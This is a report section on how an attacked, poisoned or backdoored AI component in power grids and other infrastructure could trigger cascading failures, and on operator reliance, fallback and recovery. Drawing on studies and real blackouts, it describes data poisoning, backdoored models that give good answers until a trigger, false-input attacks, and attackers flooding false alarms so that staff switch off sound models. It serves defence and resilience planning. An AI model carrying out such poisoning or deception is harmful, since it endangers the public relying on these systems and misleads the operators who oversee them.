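A digital signature doesn't help if the file was corrupted before it was signed. In 2020 intruders at the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into a product before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. A supplier that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data would likewise put a valid signature on a backdoored file. Thapa and colleagues point out that inventories and signatures can establish where a model came from and whether it has changed, but not that it will behave safely in operation.

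## How a wrong decision spreads within and between infrastructures

A compromised supplier can affect many operators at once. A fault at a single operator can also spread in a cascade, where one failure overloads or disables other parts until they fail too. How far the cascade spreads depends largely on how much spare capacity the surrounding system has when the first part fails. A misled AI component can use up that capacity without anyone losing service.

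### Three lines and a lost margin

Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major element. The earlier example, in which three 100 MW lines supply a city with 180 MW, meets the rule because any two lines can carry the load at 90 MW each.

Now suppose a misled model raises the total on the three lines to 240 MW, for instance by routing extra power through the city to a neighbouring region. Each line carries 80 MW, which is below its limit and looks normal on an operator's screen. The attack has not caused an outage, but the grid is no longer resilient to the loss of a line. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. They trip, meaning that their protective equipment disconnects them, and the city loses power.

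Under the N-1 rule, a grid with *n* equal lines that can each carry *c* may carry at most (*n* − 1) × *c*. Here that is 200 MW, although the three lines together could carry 300 MW. Between 200 and 300 MW, the grid works but isn't secure. Control-room software can check for this by simulating the loss of each element in turn. It would flag the 240 MW unless it relied on the same false data as the misled model.

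The attacker still needs a line to fail. If each line has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one of the three fails is about 0.3% a day, or 8.6% over a month. An attacker unwilling to wait that long would have to time the attack for a storm or also disconnect a line, which requires access to the equipment.

Staff may also have time to act, because a moderately overloaded line heats up and sags before it trips, which can take minutes. If the operator sheds 40 MW of load in that time, the remaining two lines carry 100 MW each and stay in service. Cutting off a sixth of the load for an hour is a resilience loss of 0.17 hours, compared with a full hour if everyone loses power for that long.

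### From one failure to the next

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), describes a simple model of overloads in which every part can carry (1 + α) times its normal load. In the three-line example, losing one line raises the load on the other two by half, so they need an α of at least 0.5 to avoid overloading. When each line normally carries 60 MW, α is 0.67 and the remaining lines can carry the extra load. At 80 MW, α is only 0.25, so they overload.

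In this model, a random failure rarely starts a cascade in a network with a few heavily used hubs, but losing the busiest hub greatly shrinks the working network. This fits the experiments on grid controllers, where an attacker that had learned which lines to cut did far more damage than one cutting lines at random. When the model is laid out on a flat surface, overloads spread at a nearly constant speed, and faster when there is less spare capacity. Using up spare capacity may therefore leave staff less time to respond, as well as making a cascade more likely.

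Operators may not know where to look for the next failure. When a line fails, its power takes other routes, so the next part to fail can be hundreds of miles away, as Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. In November 2006, the shutdown of one high-voltage line in Germany led to power failures in several other countries, including France, Italy and Morocco. About ten million customers lost power, according to *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* by Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008).

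### Four kinds of dependence

Failures can also cross from one infrastructure to another. Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of dependence between infrastructures.

| Kind | One infrastructure depends on another because | How a misled AI component could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It needs the other's output, such as electricity for pumps | A grid controller causes a power cut, and water pressure falls |
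| Cyber | It needs information from the other | A false demand forecast from a power company misleads a gas supplier |
| Geographic | Both have equipment in the same place | A controller floods a tunnel that also holds telephone cables |
| Logical | Something else connects them, such as prices or people's decisions | False price forecasts make many factories start up at the same hour |

Cyber dependencies between infrastructures grow as operators connect AI components to one another's data. An engineer can trace a pipe or a cable on a map, but may have no record of which forecasts a neighbouring operator's model uses.

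Laprie and colleagues also distinguish cascading failures from escalating ones. In an escalating failure, a problem in one infrastructure makes an independent problem in another more severe or slower to repair. For example, a misled fault detector does no harm while there are no faults, but it can turn a small fault into a large one. They call an undetected problem of this kind a passive latent error if it only keeps operators uninformed, and an active one if it makes unnecessary changes to the grid. A misled detector would usually cause a passive error, and a misled controller an active one.

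The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada was an escalating failure. Monitoring software had stopped working, so operators failed to contain a problem with the power lines before it spread across the grid. The software was not AI and nobody had attacked it, but an AI component that hid the same problem could have had the same effect.

### When two networks need each other

Power stations need communications for control, and communications equipment needs electricity, so a failure can pass back and forth between them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) set out the best-known model of this process in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, an earlier version of a paper published in 2010.

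The cascade model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Links within each network are random. Each node in A is paired at random with one node in B, and the two depend on each other.

1. Some nodes in A fail, and so do their partners in B.
2. The failures break A into pieces. Only nodes in the largest piece keep working.
3. The partners of the newly failed nodes in A fail too, which breaks up B.
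4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and *k* the average number of links per node within each network. For very large networks, the share *P* that still works at the end satisfies

*P* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node connects to the largest piece of one network. It is squared because the node and its partner both need such a connection. The formula for a single network is the same without the square. The table gives the results for four links per node.

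| Share of nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The linked networks collapse completely once the first failure exceeds 38.6% of nodes, whereas a single network falls apart gradually and fails completely only at 75%. The main result is that two linked networks need an average of at least 2.455 links per node to hold together, compared with one for a single network.

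Hubs, the few very well-connected nodes in some networks, also stop being an advantage when networks are linked. They help a single network withstand random failures because most failures miss them. In linked networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

Valdez and colleagues note that, close to the threshold, the cascade slows for a while before the final collapse, so a small intervention at that stage might stop it.

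### Objections to the model

The model leaves out most of the defining features of a power grid. It doesn't simulate the flow of electricity, its lines have no capacity limits, and a node cut off from the largest connected part of the network always fails, even if it has its own generator. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the model's creators, acknowledge that such models show how a collapse could happen but can't make precise predictions for a particular system.

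Korkali and colleagues tested how much these simplifications matter, using a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They calculated how power would reroute after each failure and added a communication network that let a control centre reduce supply or demand where lines were overloaded. They then made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link.

| Model | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of adding links |
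|---|---|---|
| Simple linked networks | A node and its partner always fail together | More vulnerable |
| Ideal smart grid | Communications keep running on batteries | Less vulnerable |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Communications may fail where customers lose power | Less vulnerable |
| Vulnerable smart grid | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communications fail | More vulnerable |

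In the two middle cases, the links did more good than harm because the control centre used them to relieve overloaded lines before they failed. Korkali and colleagues consider the last case unrealistic, since engineers design grids to avoid it. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* by Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) likewise finds that power-flow equations are essential for studying such cascades. It proposes a control policy that first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that the remaining communication equipment stays on and no line overloads.

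The criticism is convincing for accidental failures. But the benefit of the links depends on the control centre receiving correct measurements and sending sensible commands, and an attack on an AI component could corrupt either. More links would then let wrong commands reach more of the grid. Neither set of experiments tested this, so the results don't show at what point the links would start to do more harm than good.

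### The Iberian blackout

Two recent events show how fast and how far failures can spread in practice. Neither was an attack on AI.

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
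| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. The three losses in the table came to about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. If supply had returned at a steady rate, the resilience loss would have been about eight hours of full service in Spain and six in Portugal.

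High voltage caused this cascade, not overloaded lines as in the three-line example. Some generators help hold the voltage down, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose and made more generators disconnect. ENTSO-E's panel found several causes: many renewable plants couldn't adjust to voltage changes, some conventional plants did less to control voltage than expected, and the highest permitted voltage was close to the level at which generators disconnect.

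Load shedding, one of the usual safeguards, started automatically as planned, but it couldn't stop a cascade of this kind. It may have made it worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. Protective equipment helped the failure spread. According to slides from EPRI, an American electricity research institute, many renewable plants connect through shared substations, which disconnected during the cascade to protect themselves from the high voltage.

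Operators had earlier calmed oscillations in the grid by changing how power flowed. This also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. An AI adviser that had learned only to reduce oscillations could recommend changes with the same unwanted effect, even if no one had tampered with it.

The blackout stopped near the French border. A small area of France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Connections to neighbouring grids then helped Spain recover, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called the link with France crucial. A connection that can spread a failure may therefore also help with recovery, provided that it can disconnect quickly and reconnect.

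### The San Francisco power cut

Unlike the first event, the second involved AI, although nobody deceived it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

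Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

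A small excess of requests from robotaxis can cause long waits. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 95 arrive each minute, the cars get prompt answers, but if 110 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting about three minutes each. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

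Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped car blocked its way, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

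Emergency dispatchers were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides doesn't clear the cars already on the street.

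The disruption also hampered the emergency response at the substation where it began. Firefighters who reached the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that other crews could get through. The power cut had also affected Waymo's buildings, so the company had begun recalling its cars at about 3 p.m. Within a few hours, power, traffic, emergency services and a private company's remote staff had all affected one another.

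The exact contribution of the driverless cars is uncertain. SFMTA warns that the city's records aren't designed to measure it, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The comparison with the previous Saturday doesn't separate them either, because that day had no power cut. The 42 incidents are also probably an undercount, because staff had little time to write reports.

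Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. These changes reduce the cars' combined demand on remote staff, which had turned hundreds of separate delays into a citywide problem.

### How much evidence there is on attacked AI

The CSIRO survey by Thapa and colleagues gives an idea of how much researchers know about failures that spread from an AI component. They screened 250 records, mostly published between 2015 and January 2026, and kept 226. They checked each of these against 50 questions, ten for each of five topics. A source could count towards several topics.

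| Topic | Sources |
|---|---|
| New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Ways into AI systems through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Who keeps control when something goes wrong | 40 |
| Organisations' ability to respond | 35 |
| Spread between systems | 23 |

Only about one source in ten dealt with how a wrong decision spreads. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence is comparatively sparse because such cascades are hard to observe and test. The counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often cascades happen. The main search also looked for terms such as "large language models" and "foundation models", so it could easily miss studies of the smaller forecasting and control models that grids use.

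The survey identifies four ways for a failure to spread: ordinary dependence between infrastructures, faster automated decisions, shared models that can cause a common-mode failure, and protective AI that makes a disturbance worse. It also describes a possible chain in which a poisoned forecast leads to wrong instructions for power stations, then to a series of lines tripping, and finally to outages in several systems. It gives no measured results for this chain.

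Experiments have covered parts of the chain. The simulations of false temperature data went as far as load shedding. In the attack on a mobile network's energy-saving program, switching off some cells overloaded another, but this small cascade stayed within one network.

The missing evidence matters most for the later steps. The Swiss study's load-shedding rate can't simply be treated as the probability of a cascade, because operators use controlled load shedding to prevent cascades. To measure the later steps, a simulation would have to let lines trip, include the protective equipment, and compare the same faults with and without the false forecast.

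### Automatic speed and human time

Several safeguards usually stop a failure before it spreads far, and an attack on one AI component leaves most of them intact. Reserves cover the first loss. Relays, the devices that trip a line or generator, act on local measurements within a fraction of a second, so a wrong forecast from a model elsewhere can't stop them from tripping. Neighbouring operators have their own control rooms and can disconnect from a failing grid.

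These defences have limits. When a relay disconnects a line to protect it, the power shifts to other lines, as in the three-line example. The Iberian blackout shows that protective equipment can work as designed and still spread a failure, and that load shedding may not help if the problem isn't a power shortage. Control rooms are also less independent of each other when they use the same model or weather data.

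The final stage of a cascading failure in a power grid is already too fast for people to intervene, even without AI. Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed and stopped the Iberian cascade in 24 seconds. Thapa and colleagues worry that AI will make failures spread too fast for human intervention, and they contrast failures that take hours to pass between physical systems with ones that move at the speed of automation.

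Faster decisions matter more before the collapse. ENTSO-E's panel found the first significant voltage changes in Spain at about 10:30, two hours before the blackout. Staff can use such a period to restore a lost safety margin. An automated controller that changes the grid every few minutes based on false data could use up that margin faster than staff can check its decisions. A road network or water system, which normally has hours to respond, could lose some of that time.

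Slow decisions contributed to the Iberian blackout. Spanish operators had to connect shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic switching might have helped. This supports fast control of a narrow task based on local measurements, which a conventional controller could provide. It gives less support to a learned controller that runs a whole grid from data an attacker might alter.

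### AI that might contain a cascade

Some learned models could help operators keep or restore a margin. In *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to find the combination of line failures that would force the most load shedding. A large grid has too many combinations to check them all. On test grids with 14 and 118 junctions, the method took less than a minute, and its answers differed from those of conventional methods by 5.8% on average.

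In the three-line example, such a tool could warn staff that the grid had become insecure at 240 MW. But it leaves out failures that split a grid into separate parts, and these can occur in the worst cascades.

Another model helps after an attack has begun. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who targets the grid itself rather than an AI component. The attacker links a measurement at one point of the grid to equipment at another, so that small swings in voltage or frequency grow until parts of the grid fail. Disconnecting the right group of customers stops the swings from growing, but disconnecting the wrong group can make them worse. In one example, disconnecting the same junction stopped one attack and strengthened another, so a fixed list of customers to disconnect wouldn't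 work.

The system first uses a conventional signal-processing method to detect the growing swings. A neural network then uses ten seconds of data to predict whether disconnecting each group of customers would stabilise the grid. The network was trained and tested on 12,808 simulated cases from a grid with 14 junctions.

The network classified 92% of the test cases correctly, but a program that always answered "unstable" would have scored 77%, because 77% of the cases were unstable. The more useful result is that 95% of the choices it called safe were safe, compared with 23% for a random choice. It found 68% of the safe choices. Tackett and colleagues set it to be cautious because missing a safe option usually does less harm than recommending a dangerous one.

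The network recommended about 430 of the 2,561 test cases, and roughly 21 of those would have failed to stabilise the grid. For some attacks, no single disconnection would have worked. The simulation software failed on about half of the possible combinations of attack and response, so the results may not represent those combinations. All the researchers have ties to the company that makes the software.

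The method needs detailed measurements from the whole grid within seconds, which many existing control systems can't provide. Local versions could act sooner, but they could destabilise the grid if many of them disconnected customers at once. The network is also an AI component that an attacker could try to mislead. Tackett and colleagues didn't test what happens when one sensor gives false readings, although a wrong recommendation then could strengthen the attack the system is meant to stop.

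## Operators, fallback and recovery

Control-room staff can often stop a misled model from doing serious harm, but only if they notice the problem and know what to do instead. Working with AI can weaken both abilities. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as a switching step suggested by a corrupted assistant. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as an attacker intends when deceiving a fault detector.

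### Following wrong advice

Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
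|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A backdoored model could build trust in the same way, by giving good answers until the attacker triggers a bad one.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a larger experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients would soon need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when the accompanying data didn't support them. Giving staff the evidence may therefore not be enough to make them reject bad advice.

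Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An operator who can accept an AI's switching plan with one click but needs ten minutes to write another has a similar reason to accept it.

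Other studies found less over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others that did the same found only weak evidence of bias. This suggests control-room staff would be less prone to automation bias than the average volunteer. But expertise doesn't always prevent it, since the radiologists were experts too.

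People also catch some errors without help. In a laboratory experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when the advice was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice.

### Two tests with control-room experts

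*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes six runs in which two nuclear operators responded to coolant leaks in a full-scale simulator. The instruments showed the leak correctly in two runs and falsely showed normal conditions in four. The reactor core stayed cool in all six. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. They mostly followed the written procedures, leaving the diagnosis until the plant was stable. Automatic safety systems also activated.

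This was a pilot study with one crew and no AI, so it can't show how often real crews would succeed. It suggests that strict procedures help staff who don't know which readings to believe. The procedures would help much less if the attacker had corrupted them, as in the scenario by Thapa and colleagues.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a case of under-reliance. One experienced power engineer resolved faults on a simulated grid with and without a neural network's recommendations. The engineer often disregarded the recommendations and performed about the same either way. The tool identified parts of the grid by number instead of by the substation names operators use, and some of its suggestions departed from normal practice. If staff ignore a tool, an attacker could do little harm through it, but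 the utility would also gain little from using it.

Neither test gave staff advice from an attacked AI model. The medical results therefore show that trained people can follow bad advice, but not how often control room staff would do so.

Some ways of presenting advice may reduce the risk. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. Operators can quickly check a proposed switching step with a power-flow calculation, so an explanation might help there, provided the calculation uses correct data.

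The grid operator TenneT uses an AI tool called GridOptions, which gives staff several ways to relieve overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, write that this limits both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, though they don't measure the effect. They also found that staff have more time but less certain forecasts when planning a day ahead than when working in real time. It is therefore easier for staff to compare options carefully when planning for the next day than in an emergency.

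### Ignoring true alarms

Staff who see too many false alarms can start to ignore true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Ignoring alarms can be a reasonable response to a poor detector. In the earlier example of a detector for false demand data, only 4% of alarms were correct when one input in 1,000 was false. Staff who ignored every alarm would be right for 96% of alarms, but would miss every attack. An attacker who triggers more false alarms gives staff more reason to ignore them.

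Infrastructure operators have little direct evidence on how fast this happens. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a review of hospital systems, warns that tired clinicians may disregard alerts even when the patient is getting worse, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

In an alarm flood, many alarms sound at once, and all of them may be genuine. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. In the scenario with an alarm flood, participants whose system put the important alarms first made significantly fewer serious errors than those whose system presented every alarm equally. In the two simpler scenarios, the error rates didn't differ. However, an attacker who could change how the system prioritises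 alarms might hide an important one.

### Losing skill and losing attention

CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they would need if it failed. The warning is plausible, since pilots, surgeons and machine operators need practice, but it is based on expert judgement rather than measurement. The agencies recommend that staff keep practising and learn other ways to check AI output, such as reading a separate temperature sensor or listening to the machine.

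Loss of attention is easier to study than loss of skill. An operator who has only watched a screen for three hours may need several minutes to work out what is happening, even if they know exactly how to run the plant. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an experiment with 204 undergraduates in a simulated air traffic control task. Such experiments can test how well people take over from automation, but the students had no skills from years of professional practice to lose.

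To measure skill loss at a utility, researchers would have to test the same staff before the utility adopted the AI and again some years later. New employees would need separate tests, because they may never have learned to do the job by hand.

### Switching the model off

When staff switch off an attacked model, they stop the bad output but also lose the good output. How much that loss matters depends on the fallback.

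In the earlier example with 600 megawatts (MW) of reserve, an attacker who biased the forecasts raised the chance of a shortfall from 2.3% to 16%. If staff switch to an older forecasting method with errors twice as large as the model's normal ones, the chance stays at 16%. They would also have to buy enough reserve to bring the total to 1,200 MW to return the chance to 2.3%.

The advantage of the fallback is that staff know its errors are larger and can buy extra reserve to cover them, which they would have no reason to do during an undetected attack. But extra reserve costs money, and may not be available on a cold evening.

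When an AI system fails, people also have to take back the work it was doing. The California grid operator's daily outage requests take about 40 hours to review by hand, a full day's work for five analysts. If a utility with the same workload had cut its team to two, they could complete only 16 hours of that work a day, and after five working days the backlog would be 120 hours of review. The utility could postpone routine maintenance for a while, but some of the repairs in the queue might be urgent.

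The job may also have become harder since staff last did it without AI. Koster and colleagues write that renewable energy has brought more frequent overloads, narrower safety margins and more information for operators to follow. Conventional software for calculating power flows still works in principle, but its results will be wrong if nobody has added the lines and solar plants built since the utility stopped using it.

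Switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done, just as suspending Waymo's service in San Francisco didn't clear its cars from the streets. A model controlling a power grid could leave lines connected in an unusual way, and staff would have to work out whether it was safe to restore the normal layout.

### When the suspicion is wrong

Staff usually have to decide whether to switch off a model before they know if anyone has attacked it. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is under way, *H* the harm that switching off would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of doing without the model. On average, switching off is worthwhile if

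*p* × *H* > *C*.

If only 4% of alarms are correct, *H* has to be more than 25 times *C*. NESO estimates that its solar forecasting tool saves £30 million a year, or about £82,000 a day. At that cost, an alarm with a 4% chance of being correct would justify switching the tool off only if an attack could do more than about £2 million of damage a day. A large blackout would cost far more, but most false forecasts would not cause one.

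Even when an attack is real, the fallback can perform worse than the attacked model, as the fixed-time signal did in the Cologne traffic simulation.

This also lets an attacker make staff distrust a sound model. If false alarms persuade the operator to disable the model, the attacker doesn't need to deceive it. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to a non-AI system, and to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. The 4% figure is one such comparison. A fixed threshold saves time in an emergency, but an attacker who knows the threshold can try to push the system past it.

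Staff can often do something less drastic than switching a model off while they investigate. With a forecasting model, they could buy extra reserve for a few hours and compare the forecast with one from another supplier. A model that directly controls equipment leaves less time to investigate, so it makes sense to switch it off on weaker evidence if a safe fallback is ready.

### Recovering from an attack

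Operators must complete several steps before returning an attacked model to normal use. The table compares these steps for a model that received a false input and one that learned from poisoned data.

| Step | After a false input | After data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The output may conflict with other readings | The model may work normally until a trigger appears |
| Finding the cause | Compare the recent inputs with an independent source | Also examine the training data, the supplier and past updates |
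| Isolating the model | Disconnect the false feed, and perhaps continue with another | Stop using the model and any others built from it |
| Restoring trusted data | Replace the false readings | Find data from before the corruption began |
| Retraining | Not needed | Retrain on clean data or return to an earlier version |
| Returning to service | Check that the outputs are correct again | Repeat the acceptance tests and look for the trigger |

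The difference exists mainly because correcting the input, which may take only minutes, doesn't remove a fault that poisoning has put into the model.

Finding the cause may take the longest in both cases, because the symptoms can look the same. If a demand forecast is 1,000 MW too low, staff can't tell from the number alone whether the weather feed is false, the model is faulty or a large factory has changed its working hours. Running the same model on weather data from a second supplier would help. If the error disappears, the first feed is the likely cause. If it remains, a fault in the model becomes more likely. This test works only if the operator has kept the inputs, which is one reason CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs.

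The agencies also recommend keeping backups and a record of a known good state. A backup is useful only if it is older than the attack. Suppose a utility stores a new version of its model every month and finds that the latest of 12 is corrupted. If staff know the trigger, they can test a version near the middle, discard the half that can't contain the first corrupted one, and repeat, which takes at most four tests. If they don't know the trigger, all 12 versions may pass their tests, and staff can't tell which are safe.

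An old version may also forecast less accurately, because the training data for a model from nine months ago doesn't include the newest solar plants or data centres. Retraining it on newer data would correct this, but someone has to check that data first. An operator that bought a finished model may be unable to retrain it and would then have to wait for the supplier, which may have hundreds of other customers with the same problem.

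A false input can also become data poisoning if nobody removes it. Many utilities store their readings and later use them to update their models. If false temperatures stay in the archive after staff have corrected the live feed, the next update will train the model on them. Recovering from a false input therefore includes cleaning the archive, even though the model needs no immediate repair.

A fallback can restore service long before engineers repair the model. If the fallback meets all demand during four weeks of retraining, the resilience loss stops growing as soon as it takes over. If it leaves 1% of demand unmet, those four weeks add a loss of 0.01 × 672 hours, or about 6.7 hours of full service. A long repair matters mainly when the fallback is weak or uses up safety margins that the grid may need for something else.

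### Planning with power that isn't there

During recovery, staff may also make plans based on resources that don't exist. Zografopoulos and colleagues propose a measure of this problem, the decision-induced resilience deficit. It is the resilience staff expected from the reported conditions minus what the same action achieved under the true ones:

Δ*R* = *R*ₑₓₚ(*ẑ*, *u*) − *R*ᵣₑₐₗ(*z*, *u*),

where *z* is the true state of the system, *ẑ* is the reported state and *u* is the action staff chose.

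Suppose a hospital and some nearby buildings need 2 MW during a five-hour power cut. An attacker has altered the inputs to a model, which estimates that their backup battery holds 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) when it holds only 4 MWh. Staff expect 10 / 2 = 5 hours of backup and supply all the buildings, but the battery runs out after 4 / 2 = 2 hours. If *R* is the number of hours of full service during the power cut, the deficit is 5 − 2 = 3 hours.

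If staff had known about the shortage, they could have supplied only the most important 0.8 MW of demand, such as the operating theatres, for all five hours. They couldn't have avoided the shortage itself, because the false report didn't use up any energy. The resilience loss would still have been three hours of full service, since 60% of demand would have gone unmet for five hours. But the hospital would have been much better off, and staff would have had a reason to call for a mobile generator at once instead of two hours later.

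Underreporting a battery's charge can also do harm, which the deficit doesn't capture. If the battery holds 10 MWh but the model reports 4, staff might limit the supply to 0.8 MW to make it last five hours. They expect the equivalent of two hours of full service and get exactly that, so the deficit is zero. Yet the battery could have supplied everyone for all five hours, so the false report caused a resilience loss equivalent to three hours of full service. The deficit omits this loss because it compares the service delivered with what staff expected, rather than with what a well-informed plan would have delivered.

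Zografopoulos and colleagues suggest that staff check three things before acting: whether enough energy is available, whether the reported amount is close to the true one, and whether the equipment can carry out the plan. The last check matters because a well-charged battery can still fail to deliver enough power. In a simulated seven-step restoration, the equipment connecting the power source to the grid reached its limits at the sixth step, which made the seventh impossible.

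The second check is hard because staff don't know the true amount. They need an independent estimate, such as one from meters that record how much energy has gone into and out of the battery. If those meters also supply data to the model whose estimate an attacker has distorted, the two estimates may agree and both be wrong.

### What operators lose by refusing AI

The risks of AI have to be weighed against its benefits for detecting faults and restoring service. In the formaldehyde plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues, one group had an AI system that spotted faults early, explained their likely consequences and adapted the written procedure to the situation. A second group had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI reacted and recovered significantly faster.

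In the alarm flood, however, when operators most needed help, the AI didn't significantly reduce errors or improve outcomes. Each group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test what happens when the AI gives wrong advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports encouraging preliminary results from a chemical control room, where an AI adviser appeared to reduce workload and make operators more aware of the plant's condition, especially when they had too much information.

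AI can also reduce alarm fatigue. The hospital review cites a study in which a machine-learning model produced 85% fewer false alarms than the existing scoring system and missed 73% fewer cases. The study didn't establish whether patients did better as a result. Still, a utility that rejects AI because of false alarms should check how many its current system produces.

Better information about stored energy could speed up restoration after a blackout. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a simulation in which a fixed plan for reconnecting customers scored 54.2% on a resilience index. A plan that slowed down as stored hydrogen ran low scored 65.2% and supplied 12% to 15% more electricity in total. An ordinary formula set the pace, so this isn't evidence for AI in particular. It does show how much a reliable estimate of stored energy can help, whether it comes from a learned model or a gauge,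 and how much of that benefit an attacker could remove by falsifying the estimate.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how often the AI is misled. Suppose the AI normally shortens recovery by one hour but lengthens it by four when an attacker misleads it. It then saves time on average if it is misled in fewer than one incident in five. Attacks on AI components seem to be far rarer than that, so using the AI would save time on average. But an attacker can choose a day when a four-hour delay would do unusual harm, and staff who no longer know how to work without the AI might lose much more than four hours.

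Utilities can keep some of that skill by having staff handle minor faults without AI. In the example, if staff did this for one incident in ten, they would lose an average of six minutes per incident but have recent practice when they had to switch the AI off.

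## Limiting the damage from a compromised AI component

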